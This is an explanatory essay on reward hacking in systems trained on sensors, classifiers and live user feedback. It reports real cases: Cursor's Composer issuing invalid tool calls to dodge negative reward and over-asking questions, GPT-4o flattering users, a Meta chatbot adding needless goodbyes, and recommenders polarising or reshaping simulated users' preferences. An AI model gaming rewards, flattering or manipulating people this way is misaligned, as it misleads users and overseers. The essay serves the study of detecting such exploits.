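A robot that learns by trial and error on physical hardware has no simulator errors to exploit, but a program still has to score each attempt. In a simulator, the program can look up whether a drawer is open, because the simulator stores the exact position of every object. On a physical robot, the program has to work this out from sensors, so the robot may learn behaviour that scores well only because the sensor readings are wrong. The robot may also come to rely on features of the room where it practised.

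### Gaits that suited one carpet

In the late 1990s Sony evolved walking gaits for the robot dog it was about to sell as AIBO. *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots* (Hornby, Takamura and colleagues, 2005) describes a prototype that ran the evolutionary algorithm on its own processor and scored its own gaits. The robot turned to face a coloured strip at the end of a walled pen, measured the distance with a sensor in its head, and ran towards the strip for seven seconds. It then measured the distance again and checked how far it had veered off course. The score was speed multiplied by straightness, and a fall scored zero.

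The fastest evolved gait covered about 10 metres a minute, compared with 6 for the best one the engineers had designed by hand. But the sensor sometimes misread the distance, which gave a gait a much higher score than it deserved. Since the algorithm bred new gaits from high scorers, one such reading could pull the search towards poor gaits. The researchers averaged three runs for each gait and tested a gait again once it had been a parent four times. Repeating a measurement reduces random errors, but it would not correct an error that a particular gait caused every time.

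The gaits were also brittle, often performing quite differently on another surface or on another robot of the same model. They had been evaluated on physical hardware, but always on the same fairly smooth carpet, where a robot could drag its feet without penalty.

For the consumer model, the researchers laid six plastic rods across the carpet. Robots that took low steps caught their feet and fell, so higher steps evolved. The team then tested the best gait evolved on plain carpet and the best evolved over the rods, using three robots on four surfaces. The gait evolved over the rods was faster on all four surfaces, though the comparison involved only one gait of each kind. After further evolution on the rough surface, a trot of 9 metres a minute passed Sony's quality tests and went into the AIBO sold to customers.

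All these gaits did what the engineers wanted, at least on the original carpet. Like Thompson's tone discriminator, they were legitimate solutions that would have scored lower on a transfer test.

### Turning camera images into a reward

Distance is easier to measure than whether a cloth is lying neatly over a box, but using it as a substitute can teach a robot the wrong behavior. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, rewarded a robot arm for moving its gripper to the position it would be in after draping the cloth well. The arm learned to move there in a straight line, without getting the cloth over the box.

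Position can still be a reasonable measure for some jobs. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package for training robots on physical hardware, and one of its example tasks is inserting a component into a circuit board. The reward depends on the gripper's position, on the assumption that the gripper holds the component rigidly. If the component slipped, the gripper could reach the right place and earn the reward without inserting anything. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Physical AI*, that even a closed gripper doesn't confirm a secure grasp.

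Many researchers therefore use a *success classifier*, a neural network that takes a camera image and estimates the probability that the task is complete. They train it on photographs labelled as successes or failures. During reinforcement learning, the robot receives the reward

r(s) = log g(s),

where s is the current image and g(s) is the classifier's estimate. If the estimate is 1 percent, the reward is −4.6, and if it is 90 percent, the reward is −0.1. The logarithm also gives the robot some credit for getting closer, because the estimate often rises gradually as the scene comes to resemble a success.

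The classifier's estimates are reliable only for images similar to its training photographs. A robot that is learning produces tens of thousands of images, many of them unlike those photographs. They might show the arm at an odd angle or the mug half hidden behind the gripper. The classifier will mistakenly give some of these images a high estimate. Whenever the robot produces one, it gets a high reward, and training makes the movements that led to it more likely, just as a search favours controllers that benefit from a simulator's errors.

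### Labelling the robot's own images as failures

One remedy is to keep retraining the classifier on images the robot produces. VICE (variational inverse control with events), an option in SERL, does this without more human labelling. A person first supplies photographs of successful outcomes. After the robot practises for a while, the program labels every image from that practice as a failure, adds the images to the classifier's training data and retrains the classifier. The robot then practises with rewards from the retrained classifier, and the cycle repeats.

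This sounds self-defeating, because the robot's real successes also get labelled as failures. A little arithmetic shows why it can work. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success photographs and practice images. Let P(s) be how common an image is among the photographs and Q(s) how common it is in practice. The best possible classifier then gives

g(s) = P(s) / (P(s) + Q(s)).

An image that wrongly earned a high reward appears during the robot's practice but never among the photographs, so P(s) is zero and the estimate falls to zero. A real success appears in both, and if it is equally common in each, the estimate is one half, which still earns far more reward than an obvious failure. The version of VICE that Singh and colleagues developed for physical robots takes its examples of failure from the whole record of practice, so an old exploit remains labelled as a failure after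 the robot stops using it.

VICE can fail to recognize real successes that don't resemble any of the example photographs. If every photograph shows the mug with its handle to the left, a mug with its handle to the right may count as a failure. VICE can therefore need thousands of examples. It also can't distinguish two scenes that look the same to the camera, so it might not stop a robot from only seeming to grasp an object, as the simulated hand did.

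### Asking a person about the best-looking images

Singh and colleagues had a person judge only a small number of images. At fixed intervals, their program picked the image with the highest estimated chance of success from those seen since the last check, and the person judged whether the task was really complete.

A more common approach in machine learning is to ask about the examples a classifier is least certain about, but the researchers found that this didn't work well here. An exploit earns reward when the classifier is confidently wrong, so the most suspicious images are the ones the classifier rates highest. The robot is also trying to produce more of those images.

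Without VICE, both "yes" and "no" answers to the questions correct the classifier, because the program adds each image to the training data with the person's answer. When the questions are combined with VICE, a "no" changes nothing, because VICE has already labelled the image as a failure. Only a "yes" helps, by adding a real success that the original photographs did not cover and that VICE alone does not supply.

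The researchers tested the methods on a physical arm that learned from small camera images. For each task, they supplied 80 pictures of successful outcomes. The arm trained for between 90 minutes and four hours, and a person answered 25 to 75 questions, or at most about one for every 250 images. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE alone | Questions alone | VICE and questions |
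|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The combination was clearly the best, but ten trials can't establish that it never fails. A robot that succeeds only 74 percent of the time would succeed ten times in a row in one test out of twenty. Some of the fixed classifier's zeros may also be due to policies finding too little to learn from, rather than to exploits. In a simulated door-opening task, even a reward based on the true outcome failed in most runs.

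A person who answers from the picture alone can be misled by the camera too, unless they also look at the table.

### How far learning on real robots has come

Recent systems start from much more capable models. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In *ConRFT*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained one further on a physical arm, with a person ready to take over when it went wrong. The eight tasks included putting bread in a toaster and fitting a wheel to a chair. The average success rate rose from 39 percent after training on a few demonstrations to 96 percent after an average of 49 minutes of practice per task.

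ConRFT needed a new classifier for each task. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced these classifiers with one general model, VLAC, which compares two images and estimates how much closer the second is to completing a written instruction. VLAC was trained on more than 4,000 hours of video of people and robots, mostly on the assumption that later moments in a successful clip show more progress. On four physical tasks, including scooping rice and unfolding a mat, robots trained with VLAC went from about 30 percent success to about 90 percent within 200 attempts.

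The VLAC experiments also suggest that learning in a single place is easier partly because a policy can rely on that place. When several robots trained together, each needed fewer attempts as more robots were added, from 325 with two robots to 64 with eight. But a robot training alone needed fewer attempts than each robot in a pair. The researchers attribute this to the lone robot always seeing the same background, which is easier to fit. They say different backgrounds slow learning but produce a more general policy. Sony's smooth carpet had a similar effect on the walking robots.

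### A false success in a fixed work cell

Chen and colleagues list exploitation of the classifier as one limitation of their method. They warn that a robot might move its gripper to a particular position where the classifier gives a false positive, and then settle on that behaviour. They don't report that this happened in their experiments.

Suppose it did happen to a robot that fits wheels to chairs in a factory. The gripper stops just short of the chair, at an angle where the camera image looks like a completed job. The camera is bolted to the wall, the lighting is constant and every chair arrives in the same place, so the same false success occurs each time. The robot records a success rate near 100 percent.

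Moving the camera would probably expose this exploit, but nobody plans to move it, so the score won't reveal the problem. Somebody has to look at the chair, or a separate sensor has to check whether the wheel is attached. The person standing by to take over during training would probably notice, but may have left once training is over.

This failure would be easy to find once somebody checked, because the robot would make the same mistake on almost every chair. An exploit is harder to notice when the robot is also getting better at its job.

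### More right drawers and more wrong ones

In October 2026, Luo, Xu and colleagues, a different team from SERL's, reported a case of this kind in *CRITICHACK*. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a general model that scores images of a robot's attempt against a written instruction. The researchers used simulator data that Robometer did not receive to record which drawers moved.

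Over five training runs, the success rate rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points. The rate of *wrong-object failures*, in which the arm pulled the upper drawer further open and failed to open the middle one, rose by 10.9 points. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced a similar result. When the researchers rewarded the arm for how far the middle drawer had actually opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures hardly changed.

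The researchers trained all the policies in simulation, then ran some of them, without further training, on a physical arm with a matching cabinet. The table compares those policies in both settings, with 120 physical trials per row.

| Policy | Right drawer, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Right drawer, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
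| Trained on Robometer | 26.8% | 25.9% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true drawer opening | 31.3% | 15.2% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The physical trials amounted to a transfer test, and the exploit persisted. The policies trained on Robometer lost about a third of their successes on the physical robot but opened the wrong drawer almost as often as before. The figures are imprecise with this many trials. The gap in wrong-object failures between the two kinds of training was 14 points on the robot, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25. Still, this looks like a real-affordance exploit, because a real cabinet also has an upper drawer.

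Two common checks would have missed the problem. One is whether the success rate rises during training, which it did. The other is whether the reward model scores successes above failures. Given a random success and a random failure by the untrained policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85 percent of the time. But most of these failures achieved very little, so they were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

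The researchers explain the result with a formula for training that keeps a policy close to where it started. If the training is gentle, the share p of attempts with a given outcome changes at the rate

change in log p ≈ (average reward for that outcome − average reward for all attempts) / β,

where a larger β means that training holds the policy closer to its starting point. An outcome becomes more common if its reward is above the average for all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

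| Average Robometer score before training | Simulator | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| All attempts | 0.32 | 0.10 |

In the simulator, right and wrong drawers both scored about 0.3 above the average, so the formula predicts that both should increase in frequency at similar rates, and they did. On video from the physical robot, wrong drawers scored higher than right ones. The formula suggests that training the arm on the real cabinet with this reward would at first make wrong drawers increase about twice as fast as right ones. Nobody has run that experiment, but nothing in the scores suggests that physical training would avoid the problem.

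The formula also made correct predictions in advance. In a second simulated task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The researchers tried three arrangements of the cubes and used the formula to predict that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in only one. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and eliminated wrong stacks in the other two.

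To fix this, they had the program copy the simulated scene after each attempt, put every object that the instruction didn't mention back where it had started, and redraw the images for Robometer to score. Pulling the upper drawer then earned nothing, because the drawer appeared not to have moved. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials on the physical robot, compared with 24.2 percent for those trained on the original images.

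This repair relies on the simulator's record of where everything is. A robot that trains on a real cabinet has no such record, so training on hardware removes one source of exploits but also a way of correcting the reward.

Luo, Xu and colleagues suggest a check that does work on physical hardware. Before training begins, a person watches videos of the untrained policy and notes which object moved in each attempt. If the reward model gives wrong-object failures an above-average score, the developers should expect training to make them more common. The researchers applied this check to their 120 videos of the untrained policy on the real arm, and it correctly flagged Robometer. A person can label 120 attempts by hand, whereas a single training run in their study involved 5,040. Recording only success or failure would not be enough, because the reward model scored wrong-object failures very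 differently from other failures.

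## What happened when AI products were trained on feedback from live users?

Developers of chatbots and coding assistants can use customers' reactions to score each attempt, much as developers of robots can use a camera or a sensor. These reactions include whether a customer presses a thumbs-up button or keeps the code the assistant wrote. If the system keeps learning from them, the product and its users become the training environment.

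Two companies have described in some detail what went wrong when they trained on feedback from live users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer model on live use in early 2026 and released new versions several times a day. OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT users in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew the update within days.

### Most language models don't learn while people use them

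*Online training*, which means repeatedly updating a system on data from its own deployment, is still unusual for language models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in January 2026, explains that developers adjust a model in large steps before they release it. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. S&P Global likewise reports that most deployed generative AI systems don't update their weights in use. Earlier messages in a conversation are part of the text these systems respond to, which is why they may seem to learn as it goes on.

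A few developers have shortened the time between a user's reaction and an update. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports Elon Musk's claim that xAI's Grok 4.2 would improve every week from use and feedback. The claim doesn't necessarily mean that xAI retrains the model on users' reactions.

The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes an experimental system from Princeton researchers in which one component answers the user while another scores the previous answer and a third updates the weights. If the user asks the same question again, the system counts that as a sign of dissatisfaction.

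### How Cursor turned reactions into reward

Cursor first tried online training on Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

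0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Tab therefore does best by making a suggestion when p is above 25 percent and showing nothing otherwise. The trained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from not showing suggestions that users would have rejected, as Cursor intended.

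Composer does larger jobs, in which it reads and edits files, runs commands and talks to the programmer. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), most of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions with the same tools as the real product. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, so Cursor also added training on real sessions.

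Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Software converts the users' responses into rewards, and the training program adjusts the weights. Cursor then tests the new version to check that it hasn't become worse, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best on data produced by the version being trained. Using older data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

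Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

Live training can't replace training in a simulator. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Cursor's Federico Cassano points out that a model has to be good already, or nobody will use it and give feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure, adds that a simulator can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, while a real user's request yields only one. A bad attempt in a simulator also wastes only computer time.

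### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned two exploits during this live training. The first involved tool calls, the instructions it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor's software originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward when it did so.

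Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a probability p of succeeding. An honest attempt has an expected reward of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is negative whenever p is below one half. A discarded example has no effect on training, much like a reward of zero. For any task with a less than even chance of success, a broken call is therefore the better option. Tab's reward had a similar safe option, but there Cursor wanted the model to stay silent. Cursor fixed Composer's reward by counting broken calls as failures.

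The second exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour, because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Because of a quirk in the reward function, this incentive never reversed, however rarely Composer edited anything. Jackson and colleagues say that the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a change to the reward function. They caught the problem by monitoring that rate and changed the function to stabilise it, but they don't give the new formula.

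An exploit like this could improve one of the figures in Cursor's A/B test. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are simple and 20 are risky. Users keep 95 percent of the simple edits and half of the risky ones.

| Invented example | Edits made | Edits kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer attempts everything | 100 | 86 | 86% |
| Composer only asks questions about risky requests | 80 | 76 | 95% |

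The share of edits that users keep rises by nine points, but users get ten fewer useful edits. In practice, some users would answer the question and get their edit later. Cursor doesn't say that this exploit affected its published results, but the example shows why it's necessary to count the edits as well as measure the share that users keep.

More specialised tests might not have helped. Cursor has one evaluation for ambiguous requests and another for questions that Composer should answer without changing any code. A model that rarely edits code would do well on the second. A simple count of edits was more informative because it showed a change in Composer's behaviour that nobody had asked for.

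### Do users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any part of the system that collects data and turns it into reward. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulator, where it just earns a higher score, because real users are trying to get work done and will object if the model doesn't help. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

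The argument holds for many exploits. A program that hardcodes the answers to the visible tests may pass in a simulator, but a customer who needs it to handle new data will soon find that it fails. Cassano says that models can sometimes detect when they are in a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. Training on real sessions removes the reward for these tricks.

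For a user's objection to correct the model, though, the user has to notice the problem and react to it, Cursor's software has to record the reaction, and the training program has to count it against the behaviour that caused it. With the broken tool calls, the last step failed. A user may well have noticed that the task had gone wrong, but the software threw the example away. When Composer asked clarifying questions, there was no bad edit to reject. An unnecessary question may irritate a programmer, but evidently that didn't reduce Composer's reward enough to discourage it.

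Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", then raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but exploits are possible because the reward leaves something out. Neither of their two examples shows users exposing the cheating. Cursor found the excess of questions through its own monitoring and doesn't say how it discovered the broken calls.

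Some faults also appear too late for this feedback to catch them. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If somebody finds a security hole in that edit six months later, Cursor could have released more than 800 new versions of Composer by then. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, since users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should help users catch unfinished work, but not hidden flaws in work that looks complete.

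Developers can sometimes catch cheating in simulated training without waiting for users to complain. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as much synthetic data as its predecessor. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that this led to more reward hacking, which the company found and diagnosed with automated monitoring agents. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

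### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

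OpenAI collected user ratings from earlier conversations, used them with other data to train a new version, and tested that version before releasing it, rather than training the model continuously online. OpenAI had made five major updates of this kind since launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT a year earlier.

During training, several reward signals scored each response for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also suspected other changes, including how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations.

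A small example shows how a new signal can tip the balance. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w > 0.7(1 − w) + 0.5w,

which happens when w is greater than 0.25. With a weight of 0.2, training would still favour the frank answer. At 0.3, it would favour flattery. Two changes that each reduce the main signal's influence a little could therefore be harmless separately and harmful together. OpenAI had tested its changes individually before combining them, and each had looked beneficial.

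### What the tests said before release

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the finished update behaved. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. They covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured it.

The A/B tests also looked good, because the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses, and how much people use the product. The ratings were therefore used in both training and testing. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in the A/B test. Although the results came from real users of the real product, they were not an independent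 measure of whether the model gave good advice.

Only the expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, had doubts. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style and had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between a vague impression and positive figures. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

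After the release, users complained that the model had become fawning. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the problem, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

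Users exposed this exploit, as Cursor's argument implies they would, but not through the ratings that had trained the model. A thumbs-up applies to one response, and a single compliment may seem pleasant. People who talked to the model for longer could see that it praised almost everything, and they could say so in words. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

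OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them directly.

### When real users confirm the score

Two projects at Meta show why the result of a live test depends on what it measures. The first, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), trained the company's chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. The researchers built a reward model to predict these reactions. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, the reward model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users.

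The researchers then trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Automatic helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart to friendly messages at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version started saying goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation, sometimes in every response. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

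For every 100,000 messages, the most heavily trained version earned about 28 extra hearts and produced about 2,080 extra messages containing "bye". Most of the extra hearts probably came from its warmer tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the most visible change. The live test counted hearts, so it gave no sign of a problem. The researchers discovered it by reading the responses and then counting the word "bye".

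In the second project, real users did expose a failure. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, they released eight versions in about nine months, each trained partly on recent conversations with users. The main reward came from a model of human annotators' preferences, but the aim was to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much.

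The reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12's responses above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, did so only 43.7 percent of the time. In the A/B test, the number of people engaging hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards responses the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two reward models' results as a warning, and try to keep a new version's win rate from exceeding 65 percent on either.

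Version 12 in effect failed a transfer test. It had learned to score well with an automatic imitation of human judgement, and its advantage disappeared when real people judged it. The goodbyes passed the same sort of test because real people give hearts to farewells.

A/B tests can also mislead because people adjust to a new model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users' later prompts depend on the model's earlier responses. For example, if users stop asking for things that a model does badly, its average rating can rise even though the model is no better. An improvement may also not affect ratings until users discover it. Other research examines whether training on feedback can lead a model to manipulate the people who rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simulated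 users.

### What exposed each exploit

| Behaviour | Evidence that looked good | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Composer's broken tool calls | Reward | Cursor doesn't say |
| Composer's unnecessary questions | Reward | A record of how often it edited code |
| GPT-4o's flattery | User ratings, offline evaluations, A/B tests | Doubts among expert testers, then complaints after release |
| Meta chatbot's goodbyes | Predicted hearts, real hearts in an A/B test | Reading responses and counting a word |
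| Version 12's overfitting | Reward model trained on users' conversations | A second reward model and an A/B test of engagement |

Only version 12 lost its advantage when it moved from an automatic judge to real users. To detect the unnecessary questions, the flattery and the goodbyes, somebody had to look at something the reward didn't measure. These checks didn't require advanced technology, but it was hard to know what to count, or to take a tester's vague unease seriously when every figure looked good.

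The flattery may also have been easier to notice because it arrived all at once, so people who had used ChatGPT the week before could compare the two versions from memory. Users of a model that changes every five hours may never see such a clear contrast. If each update reduced the rate of some useful behaviour by 1 percent, developers who compared each version only with the previous one would probably miss the change, yet after a week the rate would have fallen by about 29 percent. To catch a gradual decline, developers need to compare each version with a much older one, or follow the same measure over many updates, as Cursor did with its record of edits.

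## Can a system that learns from people change or select the people who judge it?

Sims's creatures could fall over or twitch without affecting how the simulator measured speed, but people are less stable judges. Someone who reads a news feed every day may come to like what it shows, and someone who dislikes it may stop reading. If the feed learns from clicks, both changes alter the data used to score it.

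Suppose a feed has 100 readers. Half of them click on 80 percent of its angry headlines and the other half on 40 percent, so the average is 60 percent. If 30 readers from the less interested half leave, the average rises to 69 percent, although nobody likes the headlines any more. The average would also reach 69 percent if everyone stayed and the less interested half started clicking on 58 percent. Better headlines could produce the same rise, and the click rate alone can't show which of these happened.

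### A recommender that made its readers easier to predict

*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in its own data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike introduced the term in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) and pointed out that such a change can be desirable. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes. But if a news recommender predicts clicks more accurately because its readers have become more predictable, the researchers regard that as a form of cheating.

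The experiment used a small simulation of a news site. At each step, the program picked a reader, more often from the types of reader most loyal to the site. A small neural network chose which type of article to put at the top, and the reader clicked on an article. Seeing a topic at the top always increased that type of reader's interest in it, and their loyalty rose or fell depending on how much the top article interested them. The score measured only how accurately the network predicted clicks, not readers' tastes or loyalty.

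Krueger and colleagues compared two ways of training the network. Ordinary training adjusted it after each click to improve that prediction. Population-based training added a process much like evolution, in which twenty recommenders learned in parallel and, every ten steps, the program replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth.

With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers shifted sooner. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically a single type of reader. The researchers had designed the simulation so that every recommender would change its readers to some extent, but they found that among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, those from population-based training changed their readers more than equally accurate ones from ordinary training.

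A simpler test shows why. An agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward at each step is

reward = C(previous) − ½ C(now) − ½,

where C is 1 if the agent cooperated and 0 if it defected. Cooperating costs half a point now and earns a full point at the next step. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did. With population-based training and a large population, agents often learned to cooperate. The selection process compared agents partly on rewards that their own earlier choices had produced, so it favoured those that had invested in the future.

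Agents trained with Q-learning sometimes failed this test even without selection between agents. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to be cooperating again when it received the reward for having cooperated before, and it wrongly credited that reward to its current choice.

The researchers tried moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's investment benefited the next one to arrive. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well for the news recommender.

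Companies may create a similar incentive without intending to. A developer could train a recommender only on immediate clicks, then run several versions for a month and keep the one whose users return most often. Choosing between versions this way can reward long-term effects on users, even though the training ignores them.

A recommender that became more accurate by changing its readers should lose some of that accuracy with a new audience, so a transfer test could expose the problem even though the predictions are accurate for the existing audience.

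### Preferences that became easier to satisfy

A recommender can also learn to influence people because its training explicitly rewards long-term engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose preferences they could read directly.

They represented each user's preferences u and each item x as directions on a circle. The value of an item to a user was

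value = u · x,

which is highest when the two directions match and negative when they point away from each other. Users gradually adopted preferences that were more convenient, given what they expected the recommender to offer. In some regions of the circle they also chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage.

One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. Both drove users towards a single region of the circle, but the reinforcement learning recommender did so much more strongly. Carroll and colleagues then valued the items users chose according to three sets of preferences: the ones users had at the time, the ones they had started with, and the ones they would have developed under random recommendations.

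| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, also trained on the other two measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender was the best of the three when judged by users' current preferences, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by what users had originally wanted. Adding the other two measures to the training reward largely corrected this, with some loss of engagement.

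Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define a recommender as exploiting *user tampering* if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect users' preferences. A recommendation that changes somebody's mind doesn't count if the recommender would have learned to make it anyway.

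The experiment had five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The recommender made 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. The simulation drew on research into polarisation on social media, and made users more attached to their own side when they saw articles from the other side. The chance of a click could rise to at most 75 percent.

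Recommending only left-wing articles to this user would earn an average of 12 clicks. Suppose that showing the user ten right-wing articles first raised the chance of a click on a left-wing article to 75 percent. The recommender would then average one click from those ten and 15 from the remaining 20, or 16 in total.

The trained recommender found a strategy of this sort. It first tested the user's politics, then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, and spent roughly the second half of the session on left-wing articles, which those users now agreed with more strongly. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist couldn't be polarised in this simulation, and the recommender showed that user what they already liked. The recommender also used the strategy on simulated users it had not been trained on.

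A much simpler program earned a similar number of clicks by recommending its first ten articles at random and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Tampering therefore brought little extra reward, yet Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the system repeatedly learned to do it across training runs.

### Finding the few users who reward bad advice

A system can also raise its score by treating users differently according to what each will reward, without changing anyone or driving anyone away. Williams and colleagues showed how this can happen in a chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

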